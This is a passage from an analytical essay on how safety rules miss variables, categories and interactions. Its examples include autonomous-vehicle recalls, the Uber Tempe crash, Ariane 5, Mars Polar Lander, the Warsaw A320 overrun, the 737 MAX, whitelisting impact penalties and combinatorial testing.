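Getting out of the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but not when a school bus has stopped to let children cross. The default they shared was therefore unsafe for school buses, much as a default for a catch-all category can be. Waymo's cars had recognised the buses and stopped for their signals, so the error was not an omission. The software made a wrong prediction and then prioritised not impeding the bus over staying still. Waymo's repair reversed that priority.

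Errors involving closed freeway lanes have been harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter construction zones at speed. Six times in April 2026, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The report attributes the errors to a failure to recognise the zone, too high a priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June to address both faults.

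*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes eleven more times between October 1 and November 9, without collisions or injuries. Waymo stopped all freeway trips and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. In another incident, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Such a roadblock consists of ordinary vehicles, so software can recognise each vehicle without recognising the roadblock.

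Some hazards, such as floodwater and smoke, are not discrete objects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, which is a fault in the response. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 driverless taxis that might fail to detect heavy smoke. In June 2026 one of them drove into a fire scene that was obscured by smoke and not marked with cones. Zoox describes its repair as improving an existing ability to detect smoke, so this was at least partly a perception error.

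None of these recall reports clearly documents an object type that was missing entirely from a list. They describe what the vehicles did and contain little about the software's categories.

### Whitelisting

These repairs came after something had gone wrong. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed *whitelisting*, which does not require designers to foresee each harm. They list the changes to objects that a system may cause, and the system is penalised for all others. Whitelisting is one of several methods, called impact penalties, that penalise a system for changing its surroundings.

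For each object, the software keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to. When an action moves probability from one class to another, the system incurs a penalty proportional to the amount moved, unless that change is on the whitelist, which designers can build from videos of acceptable changes. Suppose a cleaning robot gives an object a 95% chance of being a vase and a 5% chance of being a pile of shards, and the two figures swap after the robot drives past. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the robot incurs a penalty unless the whitelist includes that change. Each whitelist entry covers only one direction of change, so a list can allow mending a vase without allowing breaking one.

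The method subtracts the penalty from the ordinary reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − P(s, s′),

where s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and P is the penalty for changes that are not on the whitelist.

TurnTrout tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, small simulated spaces made of squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist completed every world without side effects. The mechanism therefore works in a toy setting where the simulation supplies the object classes and breaking a vase changes its class, but the experiment did not test what happens when a class is missing.

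### Permissions and prohibitions

According to TurnTrout, an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers will leave something off any list they write.
2. A list of prohibitions permits every change that is not on it. If the designers forget a harmful change, the system is free to cause it.
3. A list of permissions penalises every change that is not on it. If the designers forget a harmful change, the penalty still applies. If they forget a harmless one, the system avoids it and does its job less well.
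4. A gap in a list of prohibitions therefore permits harm, while a gap in a list of permissions only costs performance.

Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is an example of the kind of loss the argument refers to. The company loses trips, but its cars cannot drive into closed freeway lanes. Beyond the stated premises, however, the conclusion requires that the penalty outweigh any reward the system could gain by incurring it, and that holding back be safe. Holding back may not be safe in traffic, since a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash. Cruise's pullover was meant to reduce that risk.

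The penalty also causes a problem that TurnTrout calls *clinginess*. It applies to unlisted changes whoever causes them, so the system has a reason to stop people from making them. If the designers forget to permit taking a chair apart, a robot could interfere with someone who is doing so harmlessly. One response is to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the system had done nothing. TurnTrout doubts that this is enough, because people also react to what the system does, and the system would still be penalised for their reactions.

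In TurnTrout's own counterexample, a robot passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive and erases the data. The object is still classified as a hard drive, so no probability moves between classes and the penalty is zero. Because the intact drive and the erased one belong to the same class, no list of permissions or prohibitions defined over those classes can distinguish them.

The asymmetry therefore holds only for harms that the categories already capture. If the software had separate classes for drives with data and erased drives, whitelisting would penalise the change even if nobody had considered whether erasing a drive was bad. Designers would have to describe the difference but not judge it. Whitelisting would also help with the wall-scratching robot if "scratched wall" were a class. It can fill gaps in the objective, but not in the model or the sensors.

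The categories may also change. In another of TurnTrout's examples, a whitelist discourages a robot from breaking up a tiled floor. If the robot later comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles, removing one no longer changes any object's class, so the whitelist no longer discourages it.

Whitelisting over the warehouse cart's four obstacle types would not protect the child, because hitting her would not change any object's class. A permission based on a different variable, such as a rule that lets the cart drive only into space its sensors confirm is empty, could protect her even though she fits none of the four types. The Cruise taxi similarly braked for something it could not identify. The empty-space rule would not stop the cart from tipping over in a sharp turn with a tall load, because the floor ahead can be empty when that happens.

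## Missing quantities, with velocity as the main case

Even if a system detects and correctly classifies every object around it, its safety rule can lack a quantity it needs. For anything that moves, the obvious example is velocity (speed and direction). The warehouse cart's rule left out the cart's own speed, and at 2 m/s the cart had 0.4 m less room than it needed to stop. At road speeds the shortfall can be tens of metres.

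A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop and averages v/2 while doing so, so it travels v²/2a. If the brakes take effect only after a delay of t seconds, it travels a further vt. With a = 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the distances are:

| Speed | Stopping distance | With a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 7.1 m | 17.1 m |
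| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 28.6 m | 48.6 m |
| 25 m/s (56 mph) | 44.6 m | 69.6 m |

Suppose a car is 30 m from a stationary obstacle and brakes at once. If it was travelling at 20 m/s, it stops with 1.4 m to spare, but at 25 m/s it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A rule that uses only position gets the same input, 30 m, in both cases. It must therefore give the same answer about whether braking now will prevent a collision, and that answer is wrong for one of the two speeds.

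With the one-second delay, neither car stops in time, and even the slower one hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. The highest speed from which a car can stop within 30 m falls from 20.5 m/s to 14.7 m/s. A rule that includes speed but ignores the delay would still accept some unsafe states.

A margin wide enough for the worst case would be as impractical here as in the cart's aisle. To cover speeds up to 25 m/s, including the delay, every car would have to stay 70 m from anything in front of it, even in a queue at a traffic light.

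The braking rate can be a missing quantity too. If a wet road halves it, the car at 20 m/s needs 57 m to stop even without a delay. Missing quantities need not concern motion. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a cooking robot whose camera-only safety filter could not reliably judge temperature and failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials.

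The velocity of other road users matters as much as the car's own. Suppose a pedestrian in the next lane is 2 m from the path of a car that will reach her in two seconds. The car can pass if she is standing still, but if she is walking towards its path at 1.5 m/s from the same position, she will be in front of it in 1.3 seconds.

### Recovering velocity from successive positions

As with the cart, software can often work out velocity from successive positions. For example, one frame of the table-tennis game Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the standard remedy for programs that learn to play from the screen is to give them the last four frames together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this provides only a short memory. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) instead used a network that receives one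 frame at a time and carries information from one frame to the next. It played Pong well even when each frame had a 50% chance of being blank.

Estimating velocity from positions is harder on a road. Small position errors can produce large velocity errors. If two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart are each wrong by up to 0.1 m, the resulting velocity can be wrong by 2 m/s. A longer record averages out some of the error. The software also has to match both positions to the same object, which is trivial with a single ball, but a car may have dozens of objects around it. Whenever the software starts a new record for one of them, that record has a position but no velocity.

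### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental self-driving software installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

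The software tracked each object it detected, calculated its heading and velocity, and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from the *tracking history*, a record of where the object had been. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using the history from before the change. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

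This is how it classed Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
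| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Radar detected her first and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity "cannot be determined", according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. Radar most directly measures motion along its line of sight, so its estimate may have contained little about her movement across the road. Her successive positions showed that movement, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

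This design may exist because tracking software often uses a different motion model for each class, and an estimate made with one model may not suit another. But where a person was half a second ago does not depend on whether the software classifies her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

Even when the software had some history, it mispredicted her path. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her class had stayed the same long enough to provide only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of new history, respectively. Both times the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would. It evidently gave more weight to the typical goal of the class than to any sideways movement in so short a record.

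The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It might still have predicted the victim's crossing from her observed velocity, but only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, which it never did. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report came out, stated that the software could not class anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's report is not entirely consistent on this. Its factual section attributes the victim's misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk, while its analysis describes software that could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross away from a crosswalk.

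The case is mixed under the test for omissions. The wrong classes were perception errors, because with the right class throughout, Herzberg would have had an unbroken history and the software might have predicted her path. The missing goal was an omission, and so was the missing link between her earlier positions and her next predicted path. A predictor that used those positions regardless of her class would have depended much less on correct classification.

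### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software then treated the situation as an emergency, which Uber had defined as requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³.

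In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, though the software did not alert her. Uber told investigators it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If, after that second, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

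The logged speeds show roughly how much difference the suppression made. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, a car covers about 23 m in 1.2 seconds. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s², the car's own braking limit, takes about 27 m. If the car had braked at once at that limit, it would not have stopped in time, but it would have slowed to about 16 mph by the time it reached her.

Even this calculation is too favourable to the software, because v²/2a ignores the time braking takes to build up. At 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Allowing for that, the stopping distance is about 40 m and the speed at impact about 34 mph. Uber's limits were well below what the car could do. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in 21 m if the brakes had taken full effect immediately.

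The earlier prediction errors used up far more time than the suppression did. From 44.6 mph, the car needed about 42 m to stop within both of Uber's limits, and it had that much room until roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds, when the software instead predicted that she would continue along the left lane, would have left enough room to stop.

### The operator and the company

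The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone, which streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

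The board named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also criticised the company for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The group had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It rarely checked the video of its operators at work, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

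Whenever Uber's software was driving, it also switched off a backup, the Volvo's factory emergency braking. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

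So the missing variable was not the only cause of the death, since an attentive operator or the factory brakes might have made up for the gap in the software. The findings on management also help explain why the gap was still there. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this hazard, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but left it out of the list that its software used to predict paths.

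Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the action suppression, allowed deceleration to increase at up to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the software also classed her correctly, the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

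### When an assumption overrides observed motion

Software can also track an object and still predict motion that conflicts with how the object is moving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a driverless car that ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The car's software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The bus slowed down with its rear section in plain view, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

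Cruise installed a fix two days later and recalled the software, which was on 300 vehicles. The software had given more weight to an assumption about the hidden part of the bus than to the motion of the visible part. This fault was not strictly an omission, because the motion of the bus was on the list.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 24E-013 covers a related problem with vehicles under tow. If the towed vehicle's rear wheels were turned sharply, it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of directly behind it, and Waymo's software might predict its motion incorrectly. A car usually travels in the direction it faces, but when it is towed at an angle, its heading and direction of travel differ, and a predictor that substitutes one for the other will make mistakes. The report does not make clear whether Waymo's software made this substitution.

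### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on June 4, 1996. About 30 seconds later its guidance failed, and it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES set up an independent board to investigate. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the following sequence:

1. Two inertial reference systems measured the rocket's orientation and motion, one active and one as a backup. Both ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.
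2. Part of this software aligned the instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but continued to run for about 40 seconds of flight.
3. The alignment code calculated a value called *horizontal bias*, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767.
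4. The value was too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The alignment code ran during flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, running the code during flight let the launch team restart without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets.

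The engineers found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity stayed low enough during the first 40 seconds, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

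The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the reference system. Those requirements therefore did not reflect the change in trajectory that made the code, which was safe on Ariane 4, fatal on Ariane 5.

The supplier had followed its specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault and the backup would still work. That assumption fails when both units run the same software, since one unexpected value can stop them both. The board argued that the units could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. The missing trajectory data therefore explains why nobody foresaw the failed conversion,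 but the failed conversion led to the loss of the rocket only because of a second design decision, to stop the processor after any exception.

The board attributed the loss of guidance to errors in the specification and design of the software, but Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real causes were failures to capture the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and faults in the design and sizing of the onboard computing system. The difference matters because protecting one conversion would be enough if the fault was only in the code, whereas a fault in the requirements could mean that other assumptions that held for Ariane 4 were still hidden in the software. The board's recommendations allow for this second possibility. They include reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values of quantities, and adding trajectory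 data to both specifications and test requirements.

### Velocity discarded and velocity without a range

Both systems had access to velocity. The Uber car's software calculated it, then discarded the history it came from before predicting a path. Ariane 5's software kept the velocity-related value throughout, but the documents did not specify how large that value could become.

Finding the two gaps would take different checks. An engineer who followed each measured quantity from the sensors to the decision could have found Uber's gap, because Herzberg's velocity disappears from the log when her classification first changes. That check would have found nothing wrong on Ariane 5, where the value reached every step that used it. There, an engineer would have had to write down the range each variable could take and compare it with the new rocket's planned flight.

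Testing could also have revealed the Ariane fault. The supplier had tested the reference system rigorously and in environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would produce. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed the system simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran that test, mainly because the Ariane 5 trajectory was not in the specification.

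## Missing interactions between variables

A specification can refer to every variable that matters and still fail because it treats them one at a time. This is an *interaction omission*: all the relevant variables are on the list, but the rule checks each one separately although safety depends on their combination. Suppose the designers of the warehouse cart have now listed both the height of the load and the sharpness of the turn:

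| | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Low load** | Safe | Safe |
| **Tall load** | Safe | Tips over |

A cart can safely take a tall load through a gentle turn or a low load through a sharp turn, but a tall load in a sharp turn can cause an accident. If the designers write one rule for loads and another for turns, and the cart moves only when both rules allow it, the rules will either permit the dangerous combination or forbid a safe one. To permit both safe combinations, the load rule has to allow tall loads and the turn rule has to allow sharp turns, so together they also allow a tall load in a sharp turn.

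In this example, the two variables together leave no fiber contaminated, but either one alone does.

The repair is a rule about the combination, and here physics supplies the formula. A cart whose wheels are a distance b either side of its centreline tips over when

a × h > g × b,

where a is its sideways acceleration in the turn, h is the height of the centre of gravity of cart and load, and g is 9.8 m/s². With b = 0.4 m, the cart can take a turn at up to 4.9 m/s² when h is 0.8 m, but only 2.45 m/s² when h is 1.6 m. A fixed limit on a that is safe for both loads would halve the acceleration available to the low one. The missing variable is the product a × h, which the software can calculate from two numbers it already has.

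### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on December 3, 1999, but never made contact after its descent. A review board at JPL, which managed the mission, concluded in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software most probably shut down the descent engines 40 m above the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 m, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor showed contact twice in a row, the software set that leg's stored touchdown state to "true". When the radar detected an altitude of 40 m, the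 software rejected any sensor that was showing contact at that moment, and then enabled engine shutdown.

Nothing set the stored state back to "false" when the signal ended. If a false signal lasted long enough, the sequence went as follows:

| Time after atmospheric entry | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown state | Sensor health | Shutdown enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | Good | No |
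| About 4 min 13 s, legs unfold | Contact, briefly | True | Good | No |
| The next minute | No contact | True | Good | No |
| About 5 min 16 s, at 40 m | No contact | True | Good | Yes |

In the last row, all three conditions for shutting down the engines hold. The lander would have been descending at about 13 m/s, and without thrust it would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s instead of the planned 2.4 m/s.

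The software tracked a touchdown signal, the altitude trigger and the health of each sensor. It checked that a sensor had signalled contact and that the lander had reached 40 m, but it did not check that the signal came after the lander reached 40 m. A sensor stuck on "contact" would have been harmless, because the check at 40 m would have rejected it. Engineers tested that case and gained some confidence in the software from the correct result, but they did not test a signal that came and went.

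JPL traces the fault to two requirements that were each sensible. The software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant, a lesson from earlier missions. It also had to ignore the readings until the lander was 12 m above the surface, later changed to 40 m. The second requirement was meant to guard against false signals but did not mention them, and the engineers left it out of the software requirements document. That document required two consecutive contact readings from a good sensor but did not specify when, so the software arguably met it.

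Some people on the project knew about the false signals from a leg test on June 16, 1997, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. After the loss, an engineer testing the next lander pressed the button that simulates touchdown too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely. The repair in that lander's software was one added line that resets the stored state.

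The fault in the code is certain, and so are the false signals in ground tests. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two consecutive readings. In each of two tests at Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the conclusion that an early shutdown destroyed it is an inference. JPL lists six other plausible causes, though it has little doubt about this one. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) states that nobody can know whether the lander got as far as its powered descent, but if it did, the engines almost certainly shut down early.

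Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* uses the term *system accident* for a loss that results from interactions among components rather than from the failure of one. In most of the software-related accidents Leveson knew of, the components had worked as specified. Checking the sensors, engines and software separately against their specifications might not reveal a problem in how they interact.

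### Lufthansa flight 2904

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's logic delayed its braking.

An A320 slows down with spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), reverse thrust and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous at the wrong moment in the air, so the software released them only when there was evidence that the aircraft was on the ground:

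| Device | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots (83 mph) |
| Reverse thrust | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80% of a calculated reference speed |

Compressing a strut took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The pilots could not override the conditions for spoilers and reverse thrust.

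The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked to the right because they expected a crosswind, but the wind had shifted behind them. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left strut did not compress until nine seconds and 755 m later. The spoilers and reverse thrust then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

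The spoiler logic assumed that either wheel load or wheel speed would indicate a landing soon after touchdown, because the wheels should spin even if the wings are still carrying much of the weight. At Warsaw, the same conditions hindered both signs. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 149 knots, about the speed at which the nose wheel touched, the wings were still lifting 49.5 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 needed to compress both main struts. The light load, worn tyres and standing water also made it easy for the tyres to *aquaplane*, or slide on a film of water, without spinning up.

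How much the water contributed to the delay is less certain. According to the official description, the wheels had to turn on both sides, so holding the left wheels off the runway would have kept the spoilers locked even on a dry surface. Three seconds after first contact, the aircraft was within a degree of level, according to the flight data. The left wheels may therefore have been skimming the runway for much of the delay, but this is an inference. Leyman writes that only one main wheel had to be on the ground and spinning, in which case the water would have contributed more. The commission's report also gives two accounts of what released the wheel brakes, a speed of 72 knots in the narrative and the reference speed in the technical description. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translates the operating manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation,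 partly to expose such ambiguities and gaps.

Leyman also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different:

| Change | Stopping point from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Devices released by one main gear and the nose gear | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning | About 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind within the limits in Lufthansa's manual, wings level | 2,225 m |

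Any of the three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. The model depends on some estimated aerodynamic values, but it puts the point where the aircraft slowed to 70 knots within 2 m of the actual one.

The official statement of cause puts the crew's decisions first. They landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have abandoned the landing. The statement adds that the aircraft's design limited their use of the brakes and that the manual gave too little information about longer landing distances. The braking logic did not include wind or water on the runway as variables, so the case is not purely one of a missing interaction. But the designers could have shortened the delay without measuring either one. The nose gear was on the runway three seconds after first contact, and Leyman notes that Airbus's A330 and A340 released their braking devices once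 one main gear and the nose gear were both down.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) gives the combined death toll as 346. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor's reading was falsely high, so MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

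While designing the aircraft, Boeing carried out functional hazard assessments, which estimate how serious the consequences would be if a function went wrong. For MCAS, the estimate depended partly on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and counteract an unintended movement of the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines this assumption. In a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the board said it was concerned that the pilots in the two accidents had not responded as Boeing assumed.

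The false reading also set off other warnings, including one that shakes the pilot's control column to signal a stall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the Ethiopian cockpit. The relevant variables were the sensor reading, the repeated movement of the tail, and the number of warnings the crew had to handle at once. A crew might respond promptly to a moving tail or a false stall warning alone, but slowly when both happen together. Boeing's assessment counted on the pilots as a safeguard against MCAS, but the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for them to respond.

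NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the 737 Max and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. The rules contributed to this gap because, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

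The pilots' responses are known to have differed from the assumed ones. The alerts plausibly caused the difference, but this is an inference, because the board issued its recommendations while both accident investigations were still under way and did not analyse the pilots' actions. Besides crew workload, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was also a weak point. If MCAS had compared two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, the crews would probably not have had to counteract it.

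### Counting the combinations

As the list of variables grows, the number of possible interactions soon becomes too large for designers to check each one. A list of 20 variables has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four. At one minute each, an engineer could consider the pairs in just over three hours and the triples in 19 hours. Considering all 1,048,555 combinations of two or more variables would take about two years without a break.

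Robots that handle household objects have this problem even with a single relation. A robot may safely carry a cup of water, or a book over a laptop, but it should not carry the water over the laptop. *Semantic safety* covers harm that depends on what objects are and how they relate. A separate rule for each type of object fails here for the same reason as the cart's separate limits on loads and turns. With 50 types of object, there are 2,500 possible pairs of a held object and one underneath, even before considering whether the cup has a lid or the laptop is in a waterproof case. A general-purpose AI model could judge pairs that nobody has listed, but testing it only on dangerous pairs would reveal little, because a model that never allowed water to be moved would get a perfect score. A fair test would also include safe pairs, such as the water over a sink and the book over the laptop.

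Testing software requires less work than considering combinations one by one, because each test sets all the variables at once and so covers one setting of every pair. For 20 on/off variables, eight tests are enough to cover all four settings of all 190 pairs:

1. In the first test, switch every variable off.
2. For each variable, choose four of the other seven tests in which to switch it on. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so every variable can have a different set.
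3. Take any two variables. Two sets of four drawn from seven tests must overlap, so in some test both variables are on.
4. Since the two sets differ, there is also a test in which only the first variable is on and another in which only the second is. The first test covers the case where both are off.

Trying every possible state of the 20 variables would take 1,048,576 tests.

### How many variables trigger a software fault

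Whether testing pairs of variables is enough depends on how many variables have to combine to trigger a fault. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated this in a series of studies between 1999 and 2004. They examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database and software for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to NIST, only the faults in the collision-avoidance software were planted deliberately.

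*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred only when an altitude adjustment was set to 0 m and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately could miss this failure, but testing all pairs of settings would catch it. In one web server, a single value, such as a file name that was too long, was enough to trigger about 40% of failures. Another 30% required two values together, and almost 90% required three or fewer.

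The other software showed a similar pattern. Most failures involve one or two variables, and progressively fewer involve three or more, which Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) call the *interaction rule*. NIST reports that across thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved no more than six variables. The share of faults that testing all pairs could have identified varies much more, from 50% to 97% in other studies that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite.

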